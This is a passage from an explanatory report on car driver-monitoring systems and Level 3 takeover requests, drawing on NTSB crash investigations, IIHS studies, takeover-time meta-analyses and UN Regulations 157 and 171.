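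NTSB describes how this worked in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. After 5 seconds of continuous gaze at any other zone, a warning appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. A driver who is already looking at the instrument panel gets only the visual warning at first, and the chime 3 seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. It then brakes, either to about 6 mph or, if it cannot detect the lane lines, to a complete stop.

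Tesla's Autopilot, another Level 2 system, had a harsher last step in 2020. It slowed the car to a stop and then locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

These last steps are also dangerous, because a car that stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle, like the Honda in San Antonio. Designers therefore want the early alerts to regain the driver's attention in most cases, so it matters when the timer starts and what resets it.

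### What the sensors can and cannot infer

The simplest common sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Torque suggests that a hand is on the wheel, but doesn't show where the driver is looking. The sensor can miss a hand that rests without turning the wheel, and a weight hung on the rim can register as a hand. Detection also depends on how much torque the software requires. In a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for 25 seconds of them, according to the NTSB. Some manufacturers instead fit a wheel that senses touch, which can detect a motionless hand but not whether the driver is watching the road.

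A camera gives more direct evidence. Most of these cameras light the face with infrared, which the driver cannot see, so they work at night. The software estimates the direction of gaze from features such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes, and can use the position of the head when glasses or eyelids hide the eyes. Ford's estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or 2.6 inches at a distance of 36 inches. The software also divides the driver's view into crude zones. Ford's counts a look through the side window as a look away from the road, even when the driver is rightly checking over their shoulder before changing lanes.

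Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature checks for drowsiness by monitoring for irregular steering, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering. The driver also has less to keep them awake during that time.

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show whether a driver is paying attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects people who take their hands off the wheel to take their minds off driving too (Spotlight PA, 2026). The best evidence I know of is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. Near the end, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the automated car did not react. Twenty-one people hit the object although they were looking at it. They had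 come to expect the car to handle such objects, and a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive until impact.

### The last half-minute in San Antonio

The driver of the Ford in San Antonio was driving home to Houston and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. BlueCruise was holding a steady speed. At the 74.7 mph recorded on impact, a car covers about 110 feet (33 metres) every second. The road was straight and lit, and the stationary Honda was in view from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. The timings below come from the NTSB, and I calculated the distances from the impact speed.

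| Seconds before impact | Distance from the Honda (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3,180 | The car warns the driver, who has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 12 | 1,300 | The Honda comes into view |
| 8 | 880 | The car warns him again, after another look away of at least 5 seconds |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 548 to 394 | He looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 394 to 351 | He looks ahead |
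| 3.2 to 1.6 | 351 to 175 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 to 131 | He looks ahead |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 131 to 22 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 22 to 0 | He looks ahead |

In the last 5 seconds the car travelled 548 feet, and for about 438 of them the driver was looking at the screen. He looked ahead three times, for about 1 second in all, and never for longer than 0.4 seconds. (One passage in the investigators' report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but its list of individual glances adds up to 1 second.)

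Throughout those 5 seconds the monitoring software rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. Its rules called for an alert only after 5 seconds of unbroken gaze away from the road, and a forward look of 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 22 feet at this speed, reset the timer to zero.

The driver needed longer than that to recognise the danger. At night in light traffic, the main sign that a car ahead is stationary is that its image grows, which takes time to notice. He also had little reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

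The driver looked at the screen three times in those 5 seconds, each time for less than 2 seconds. NHTSA's guidance to manufacturers on in-car screen design recommends 2 seconds as the limit for a single glance. But even glances within that limit can leave a driver almost blind to the road when they come close together. Counting the two earlier warnings, NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

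The second warning is the most troubling part of the record. When it sounded, the driver had been looking away for at least 5 seconds, so he had not been watching when the Honda came into view. He still had 8 seconds, enough for an attentive driver to change lanes, as a woman driving some way ahead of him had just done. But he could silence the warning with a glance lasting a fifth of a second. He later told Ford that he did not remember any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road.

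### Timers that reset and timers that accumulate

The alternative is to add up the time a driver spends looking away. The October 2025 test protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls for an alert after a single look away of more than 3 seconds, and also when shorter looks add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The count restarts only after the driver has looked ahead for 2 seconds.

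These rules give very different results for the same behaviour. I calculated the results in the table below for four simple patterns, each repeated without a break.

| Pattern of gaze | Share of time looking away | First alert, Ford's 2022 timer | First alert, Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away | 100% | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 4.8 seconds away, 0.2 ahead | 96% | Never | 3 seconds |
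| 1.6 seconds away, 0.4 ahead | 80% | Never | 12.4 seconds |
| 2.9 seconds away, 2 ahead | 59% | Never | Never |

The third pattern is close to what the driver in San Antonio was doing at the end. Under Ford's rule, he could have continued that way to Houston without another alert. The last pattern satisfies both sets of rules, although the driver looks away more than half the time. A determined person could learn to drive like that, but it would be harder than glancing up for a fifth of a second.

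It is unclear whether Euro NCAP's rules would have prevented the crash. The 3-second limit would have sounded the chime at least 2 seconds sooner, when the Honda was more than 1,000 feet away. If the driver never looked ahead for 2 full seconds between the two warnings, he would have reached the 10-second total at about the time of the second warning, which he got anyway. Nobody knows whether he looked ahead that long, because the car recorded individual glances only for the last 5 seconds.

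The larger difference is what restarts the count. The stationary car was less than 900 feet away on a lit road. Looking ahead for two seconds would have given him a much better chance than looking for 0.4 seconds, although the people in Victor's experiment looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it.

An accumulating timer will also flag drivers more often when they look away for good reasons, such as checking a mirror or a junction sign. Alerts that seem unfair could lead to the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. I still think the change is worth making, because a timer that resets after a 0.2-second look at the road gives almost no protection against a driver who keeps glancing at a screen. In its report on the crash, the NTSB recommended that Ford make its new cars detect accumulated short distractions.

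### A phone in front of the road

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The crash happened at 3:16 a.m., when the Ford was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its driver had been drinking. The car had warned her 26 seconds before the impact that she was looking away, but the software recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last 5 seconds.

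However, a photograph that the monitoring camera took 2 seconds before the impact shows the driver facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators thought she was probably using a phone.

In November 2024 they tested whether the camera could distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. A man sat in the driver's seat of a parked Mach-E, in a position matched to hers, and held a phone on top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether the phone was upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone there, it correctly classified his gaze as on the instrument panel. The phone was high enough to raise his gaze into the windscreen zone, and the camera, which faces the driver from the steering column, could not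 detect what was blocking his view.

The test involved one man, three inches taller than the driver in Philadelphia. It shows only that she could have used her phone this way without an alert. She also had problems that no gaze camera of this kind would have solved. At 71 mph, the stationary cars were in view for at most about 5 seconds, and another car swerving out from in front of her shortly before the crash cut that time further. At the speed limit, she would have had up to 7.9 seconds.

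Ford answered that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, 2026). Before the hearing, the company had called BlueCruise a convenience feature that followed industry standards (Claims Journal, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, 2026). WardsAuto reported that Ford also pointed to alcohol as a factor in both crashes.

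The crash reports do not contradict the claim about defects, but that claim does not answer the investigators' criticism of the design. The system was working as Ford intended when it rated the San Antonio driver as attentive. The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda, and police saw no signs of intoxication in the man using BlueCruise.

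Ford also had early evidence that drivers might behave this way. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company research from 2018 and 2019 in which some drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the graphics and alerts before the launch. It also said its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, a claim that does not cover inattentive drivers.

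### How drivers adapt to the alerts

Two studies looked at how people change as they get used to monitoring, a change that a single crash cannot show. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, worked on them with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants in both studies borrowed a car for about a month, and the researchers recorded how they used it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the results.

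In the first study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. On highways they ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had improved attention reminders, did not, although its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The reminders may not explain this difference, because after the second group the researchers recruited only people who drove a lot on highways. The researchers declined to attribute the difference to the updates.

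The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only through steering torque. If it detected no torque for a short time, it showed a written reminder and a flashing blue light, followed by louder and more urgent warnings. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles. In roughly half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough.

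Over the four weeks, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. The researchers' video suggests that drivers were becoming less attentive, though Tesla might conclude the opposite if it had only the escalation figure. In the period around each warning, drivers spent more of their time looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel than they had at the start. They had learned how long they could wait and how small a nudge would stop the alert, and they took their hands off again sooner once it had stopped.

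Drivers usually responded to the alerts within about 3 seconds, but the alerts trained them only to nudge the wheel. Ford's timer would probably train drivers to glance briefly in the same way, since a glance of 0.2 seconds is enough for it, although the Tesla study did not test a gaze camera.

The 14 drivers show that this kind of learning can happen within a month, but they are too few to estimate how common it is among Tesla owners, because one unusual person can change the figures substantially. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for a single driver. The Volvo study is stronger on one point, because it compared each person's assisted and unassisted driving. Even so, people may switch the system on when the road is quiet and they would be more tempted to pick up a phone even without it.

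The cars studied are also old, and neither set of figures applies to new ones, because Tesla has since added checks with a camera inside the car and Volvo has changed its system too. The finding most likely to hold for newer cars is that drivers learn what a monitoring system measures and do what is needed to pass its checks. Neither study measured crashes, so we can't tell from them how much danger the extra distraction added.

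### The Tesla recall

US regulators have no rule for driver monitoring, but they can order a recall if they judge that a weak system makes a car unsafe. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The company did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to fix the problem.

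Tesla's fix was an over-the-air software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. It also added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from the highways it was meant for. Drivers who repeatedly failed to respond could temporarily lose access to the feature. Tesla did not limit Autosteer to suitable roads, although Ford does this with its hands-free BlueCruise system. *Consumer Reports*, a US product-testing magazine, found that people could still use Autopilot in an updated car with the cabin camera covered.

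NHTSA closed its first investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes. It found a pattern in about half of them, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for such a permissive system.

On the same day it opened a second inquiry to examine whether the recall had worked. It had learned of further crashes in updated cars, and soon afterwards put the number at 20. It also noted that part of the fix took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. More than a year later it had not published a conclusion.

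Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed. Two million cars cover a lot of miles, and we would need to know how many were driven on Autopilot before and after the update to tell whether the crash rate had changed. NHTSA's objection to the design seems stronger to me, because a safeguard against inattentive drivers should not depend on those drivers choosing to keep it on.

### Requirements in late 2026

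Manufacturers now face very different requirements depending on where they sell their cars. The most detailed law is UN Regulation 171, which sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems in the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries that apply it. It came into force in September 2024. At first it covered only driving with hands on the wheel, but later amendments allowed for hands-free driving on highways. The United States does not apply the regulation.

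The European Union has a separate rule on distraction warnings that also covers manual driving. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP and IIHS publish ratings, which a manufacturer can legally ignore, though this somewhat harms its reputation.

| Scheme | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Law where countries apply it | The car must monitor hands and gaze, ask for eyes on the road after at most 5 seconds, stop if the driver stays unresponsive, and lock out drivers who repeatedly disengage |
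| EU distraction warning | Law for all new cars | The car must warn a driver who looks away for too long, with or without automation; above 50 km/h the limit is 3.5 seconds |
| Euro NCAP | Needed for a top rating | An alert after 3 seconds, or after 10 seconds in total within 30; detection of phones, including one held at the top of the wheel |
| IIHS safeguards | Voluntary rating | Accurate tracking of eyes and head, detection of a phone-like object in the hand, and resistance to tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
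| US federal rules | None for driver monitoring | Nothing specific; NHTSA can seek a recall |

Ford's 2022 limit of 5 seconds for a single look away matches the UN figure, so tightening it alone would not have brought the car up to Euro NCAP's standard. The bigger gaps were that the system did not count short looks away and did not detect a phone on the steering wheel.

In its first safeguard ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise. The NTSB notes that IIHS and *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. Both can be true, because a system can compare well with others that are mostly poor and still be poor itself. According to Fortune (2026), the NTSB's board made clear that its concerns apply across the industry.

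The United States has been slow to write its own standard. After an earlier Tesla crash, NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop one together. In 2025 NHTSA told NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to proceed alone. It presented early research results that November. In March 2026 NTSB asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that adds up short glances, recognises a phone in the line of sight and repeats its alerts quickly. NTSB can only make recommendations, so the decision rests with NHTSA.

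Ford has meanwhile reached version 1.4 of BlueCruise, and its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Both cars in the fatal crashes ran version 1.0, the latest available for them at the time. The monitoring recommendations to Ford and NHTSA cover only new vehicles, so even if both accept them in full, nobody would have to change the timers in cars already on the road.

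## Handing control back to the driver

The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. The handover's success then depends on how quickly the driver can resume driving and how long the software can keep driving in the meantime. Researchers have measured drivers' takeover times in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. A United Nations regulation requires the software to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request, which is much longer than the average driver needs but may not be enough for everyone.

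### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads on a tablet, and the stretch of road where the system works is about to end. The takeover goes roughly as follows:

1. The software detects that it is approaching its limit.
2. It issues the request, usually a sound and a symbol, sometimes with a vibration.
3. The driver notices the request and looks up.
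4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how they are moving and what the problem is.
5. The driver puts down the tablet and moves hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
6. The driver decides whether to brake, change lanes or simply carry on.
7. The driver brakes or steers, and the automation switches off.
8. The driver settles the car in its lane at a suitable speed.

These steps overlap, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before working out why. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list four moments that researchers commonly time: when the eyes first move, when they reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first brakes or steers. Takeover time usually means the last of these. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a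 review of 100 articles, report that experimenters typically count it from the request until the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal by more than 10%.

The results depend on which moment researchers measure. According to the review, drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in easy and difficult situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time to their first deliberate input varies much more.

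Even that input shows only that the driver has started driving, not that they are driving well. In the simulator experiment *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues followed drivers for longer and found that the drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A driver who takes over in 3 seconds by the usual measure can therefore still be weaving slightly half a minute later.

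A handover can be planned or sudden. A car may know well in advance about the end of a motorway, roadworks or bad weather, but an obstacle that enters the lane gives hardly any notice. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, argues that cars need an automatic response for sudden cases, because a person cannot be expected to intervene in time. Yet most of the experimental evidence comes from urgent situations. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 295 come from conditions in which a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as possible.

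### How long drivers take

Those 520 averages come from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes how much the averages differ between experimental conditions. Individual drivers differ more than these averages do.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that directly compared two conditions, which is the best way to isolate a cause. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

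| Change in conditions | Effect on takeover time (seconds) | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 | Five or fewer |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 | Six or more |
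| A request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 | Five or fewer |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 | Six or more |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 | Five or fewer |

The largest reliable effect is that drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. Across all the experiments, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. The 19.79-second average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, which is sensible. Takeover time therefore partly reflects what drivers choose to do, so a longer takeover is not necessarily worse.

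Handheld devices are a clearer problem, because the driver first has to put the device down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that this movement takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Their statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between experiments, gives a smaller delay than the direct comparisons. In the model, a typical urgent Level 3 takeover takes 2.15 seconds with free hands and 2.71 seconds with a handheld device. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, so watching a film on a mounted screen would be safer than watching it on a phone held in the hand.

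Age had no consistent effect on takeover time in the six experiments that compared age groups, even though some included both people in their twenties and people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may take over promptly out of caution or get less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took 4.33 seconds to take over after reading and younger drivers took 3.61, and another that found no significant difference. There is very little evidence about drivers over 80.

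A third review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020), is narrower and in one way more relevant, because it covers only Level 3, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed experiments on Level 2 and Level 3. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), Weaver and DeLucia tested the effects of the time budget, of other tasks and of the information the car gives the driver. Liang and colleagues report that Weaver and DeLucia, too, found that the time budget affects both how fast people take over and how well they do it.

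Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when given 5 seconds of warning, and in 2.89 seconds when given 7. The faster group was not safer, since a short warning tends to produce hard braking and abrupt steering. A manufacturer that reported only takeover times could therefore make a worse design look better.

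### Hazards, readiness and the form of the request

The hazard may matter more in a takeover than what the driver was doing beforehand, which is the focus of most takeover research. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) exposed each participant to two kinds of hazard in a simulator, a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road. Participants had no other task, held a conversation or did an exercise that loaded their working memory.

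Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable when they encountered the pedestrian than when they encountered the crash. This is plausible, because a driver has to predict where a pedestrian will go, while a wreck stays where it is. The other tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. Neither task involved looking away or holding anything, so the experiment does not contradict the finding on handheld devices. The drivers were also supposed to monitor the automation, as at Level 2.

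Azimi and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity to try to measure how ready a driver is, but these measures gave less consistent results. Earlier work by Liang used a simpler indicator, asking people to rate how demanding a takeover was and how capable they felt of handling it. Those who felt they had less capacity to spare took longer. A car cannot give its driver a questionnaire before each takeover request, so designers would need a sensor that measures the same thing.

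Designers have more control over the request. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review varied the signal for people who were watching a video:

| Signal | Average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.42 |
| Sound only | 2.23 |
| Vibration only | 2.18 |
| Visual and sound | 1.97 |
| Visual, sound and vibration | 1.95 |
| Visual and vibration | 1.88 |

Two signals worked better than one, but adding a third brought no further improvement. The differences are small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of about 1 second in each condition. A driver wearing headphones and looking at a screen can still feel vibration, a practical advantage that the averages do not reflect.

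Zhang and colleagues did not find that drivers took back control faster when a signal pointed towards the hazard, for example by vibrating one side of the seat. Such signals might still help drivers choose the right response, which takeover time does not measure.

Estimates of how much a takeover request helps vary widely. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times 64.7% shorter, a far larger effect than the 0.58 seconds in the table above. It also finds that heavier traffic shortens takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it lengthens them. The direction of some effects is therefore in doubt, and the estimates are not precise to the decimal places given.

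### When takeover time exceeds the time budget

A takeover fails when the driver's takeover time exceeds the time budget, which is how long the car can still cope. If the driver needs 8 seconds and the car can cope for only 7, nobody is in effective control for the last second. The share of takeovers that fail therefore depends on the slowest drivers.

An average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, because takeover times are skewed to the right. Nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but some people take several times as long as most. Liang and colleagues found this pattern across the literature. Researchers often describe such data with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 averages better than an ordinary bell curve did. Applying it to individual drivers is a reasonable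 assumption.

For a group with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the calculation is:

- σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)
- μ = ln *m* − σ²/2
- share who miss budget B = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For the older drivers who had been reading, *m* is 4.33 seconds and *s* is 1.84 seconds, so σ is about 0.407 and μ is about 1.383. A 7-second budget is then 1.38 standard deviations above μ on the log scale, and 8.3% of drivers miss it. A 10-second budget is 2.26 standard deviations above μ, and 1.2% miss it.

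The next table repeats the calculation for four groups from Liang and colleagues' review. The last two columns apply a stricter test, based on an experiment in the review that found drivers needed at least 4 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard to keep collisions to an acceptable rate. To leave that margin, a driver with a 7-second budget has to take over within 3 seconds, and a driver with a 10-second budget within 6 seconds.

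| Group | Mean (SD), seconds | Miss 7 s | Miss 10 s | Leave under 4 s of a 7 s budget | Leave under 4 s of a 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 (0.97) | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 28% | 0.6% |
| Younger, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 (1.17) | 1.1% | 0.04% | 63% | 3.5% |
| Younger, reading, light traffic | 3.61 (1.79) | 5.0% | 0.8% | 56% | 9% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 (1.84) | 8.3% | 1.2% | 76% | 16% |

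Giving the older readers exactly their average of 4.33 seconds would leave about 42% of them without enough time. Ignoring the skew is also risky, because a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of these drivers beyond 10 seconds, about a twelfth of the log-normal figure.

These percentages are rough. The drivers who had been reading faced little urgency, and some would presumably have hurried if the car had given them only 7 seconds, so their figures may be too high. On the other hand, the calculation extends a curve well beyond the times that small experiments can measure, and it leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep. The comparison between the two budgets is more dependable than any single figure. Three more seconds cut the share of readers who miss the budget to about a sixth.

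For years, researchers used 7 seconds as the standard time budget for a distracted driver to take back control. Gold and colleagues, whose experiment helped establish that standard, had found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic after 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues tabulate experiments with recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budget exceeds the measured takeover time by 6 seconds, so most of the budget is for what the driver does after first touching the controls.

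### The cost of a longer budget

For a planned handover at the end of a motorway, a car can give the driver a minute to take back control. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The range of a car's sensors limits how early it can warn the driver about anything it has to detect by itself. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and more than 2 kilometres in a minute. No sensor on the car can reliably identify a problem 2 kilometres ahead, so to give a minute's warning the software would have to issue requests on weaker evidence, and more of them would be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and warnings from other vehicles as ways to give drivers more time.

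A driver who looks up after an early request may also see an ordinary road and think the request was a false alarm. Liang and colleagues consider this dangerous because the driver may go back to reading. After repeated early requests, drivers could learn to wait, much as Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore a reminder.

Giving drivers more time to take over helps less as the time increases. In one experiment, researchers gave drivers between 3 and 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds enough for a safe and efficient takeover. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve with more time, level off and then slowly decline. They inferred this curve from the general pattern of the literature and have not yet measured it, so the position of the peak is unknown.

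One proposal is to vary how much time drivers get to take over. The car would predict how long this driver will need on this road and add a margin. That would suit drivers better than one fixed number, but the car could underestimate the time a driver needs and issue the request too late. A fixed minimum, with more time when the car predicts a slow response, would avoid the worst cases.

### What the experiments leave out

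Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. People in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt, which could make them slower to react. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants also know they are in an experiment. Anyone who has volunteered for a study of automated driving will suspect that the automation is about to stop working, which would make them quicker to react.

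Participants also get faster with practice. Their second takeover is about a second faster than their first, and in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions. An owner whose car has not issued a takeover request for three weeks is closer to a first-time participant, except that the participant has just had the procedure explained.

Liang and colleagues calculated that test drivers for four companies in California took over in 1.14 seconds on average across 1,143 cases on real roads. Company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But the companies employed these drivers to watch the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

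Published averages of takeover time leave out drivers who never respond, because a participant who does not react before the simulated crash has no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who is asleep.

The car may also fail without issuing a request. If its sensors do not detect a stationary lorry, the software receives no signal that it has reached a limit. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes 34 average takeover times from conditions with no request, and their mean, 2.40 seconds, is shorter than the 2.75 seconds for conditions with one. This does not show that drivers are safe without a request, because those experiments mostly concerned Level 2, where people were already supposed to be watching, and timing started when something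 visible happened. A Level 3 driver who is reading has no reason to look up, so no time budget helps, and safety depends entirely on the software detecting its own mistakes.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away. It requires the car to be able to complete a three-stage handover without the driver, in case the driver is slow to respond or absent.

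The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. When the car can foresee an event that requires one, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event or a fault, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so if the driver unfastens the seat belt, leaves the seat, or shows no sign of being available and then fails to react to a warning.

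The system then keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless something is in the way. Within 4 seconds the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system may hand over control only after confirming that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. The regulation therefore requires more than first contact with the controls, but much less than a return to normal driving quality.

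If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane and braking no harder than about 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. The car can start the manoeuvre at once if there is a severe fault.

On these figures, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking, so it must issue the takeover demand at least about 200 metres before a planned event. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 525 metres.

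A driver who misses the 10 seconds therefore does not automatically crash, as they would in most simulator experiments. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or avoid it without waiting for the driver. The remaining danger is that the car stops in its lane. This causes little surprise in a traffic jam, where the regulation's first version allowed these systems to operate. On an open motorway, where the regulation now permits 130 km/h, a stopped car is the kind of obstacle that the Ford in San Antonio hit.

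In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first manufacturer to meet the international requirements, and it sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Liang's thesis gives the system's time budget as 10 seconds, the regulation's minimum. Mercedes said that if the driver did not respond to increasingly urgent prompts, the car would brake to a standstill with its hazard lights on, call the emergency services and unlock its doors for rescuers. The car also had duplicate steering, braking and electrical systems so that it could keep driving during the waiting period if one failed.

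Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's German speed limit from 60 to 95 km/h. The low speeds limited what could go wrong in a handover but gave customers less for their money.

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

The withdrawals that S&P Global described in April have gone ahead. In *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, Padeanu (2026) confirmed in November that the revised Mercedes S-Class and EQS came out without Drive Pilot and that the revised BMW 7 Series lacks its equivalent, Personal Pilot L3. Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system certified for US drivers, so its withdrawal leaves new-car buyers there without one.

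Other companies have not filled the gap in Europe. Stellantis called its system ready in February 2025 but later shelved it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). In Japan, Honda leased out only about 100 of its Level 3 Legends before it stopped making the model. Level 3 is advancing mainly in China. In December 2025, the Chinese industry ministry licensed two models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, but only for trials by designated operators on specified roads.

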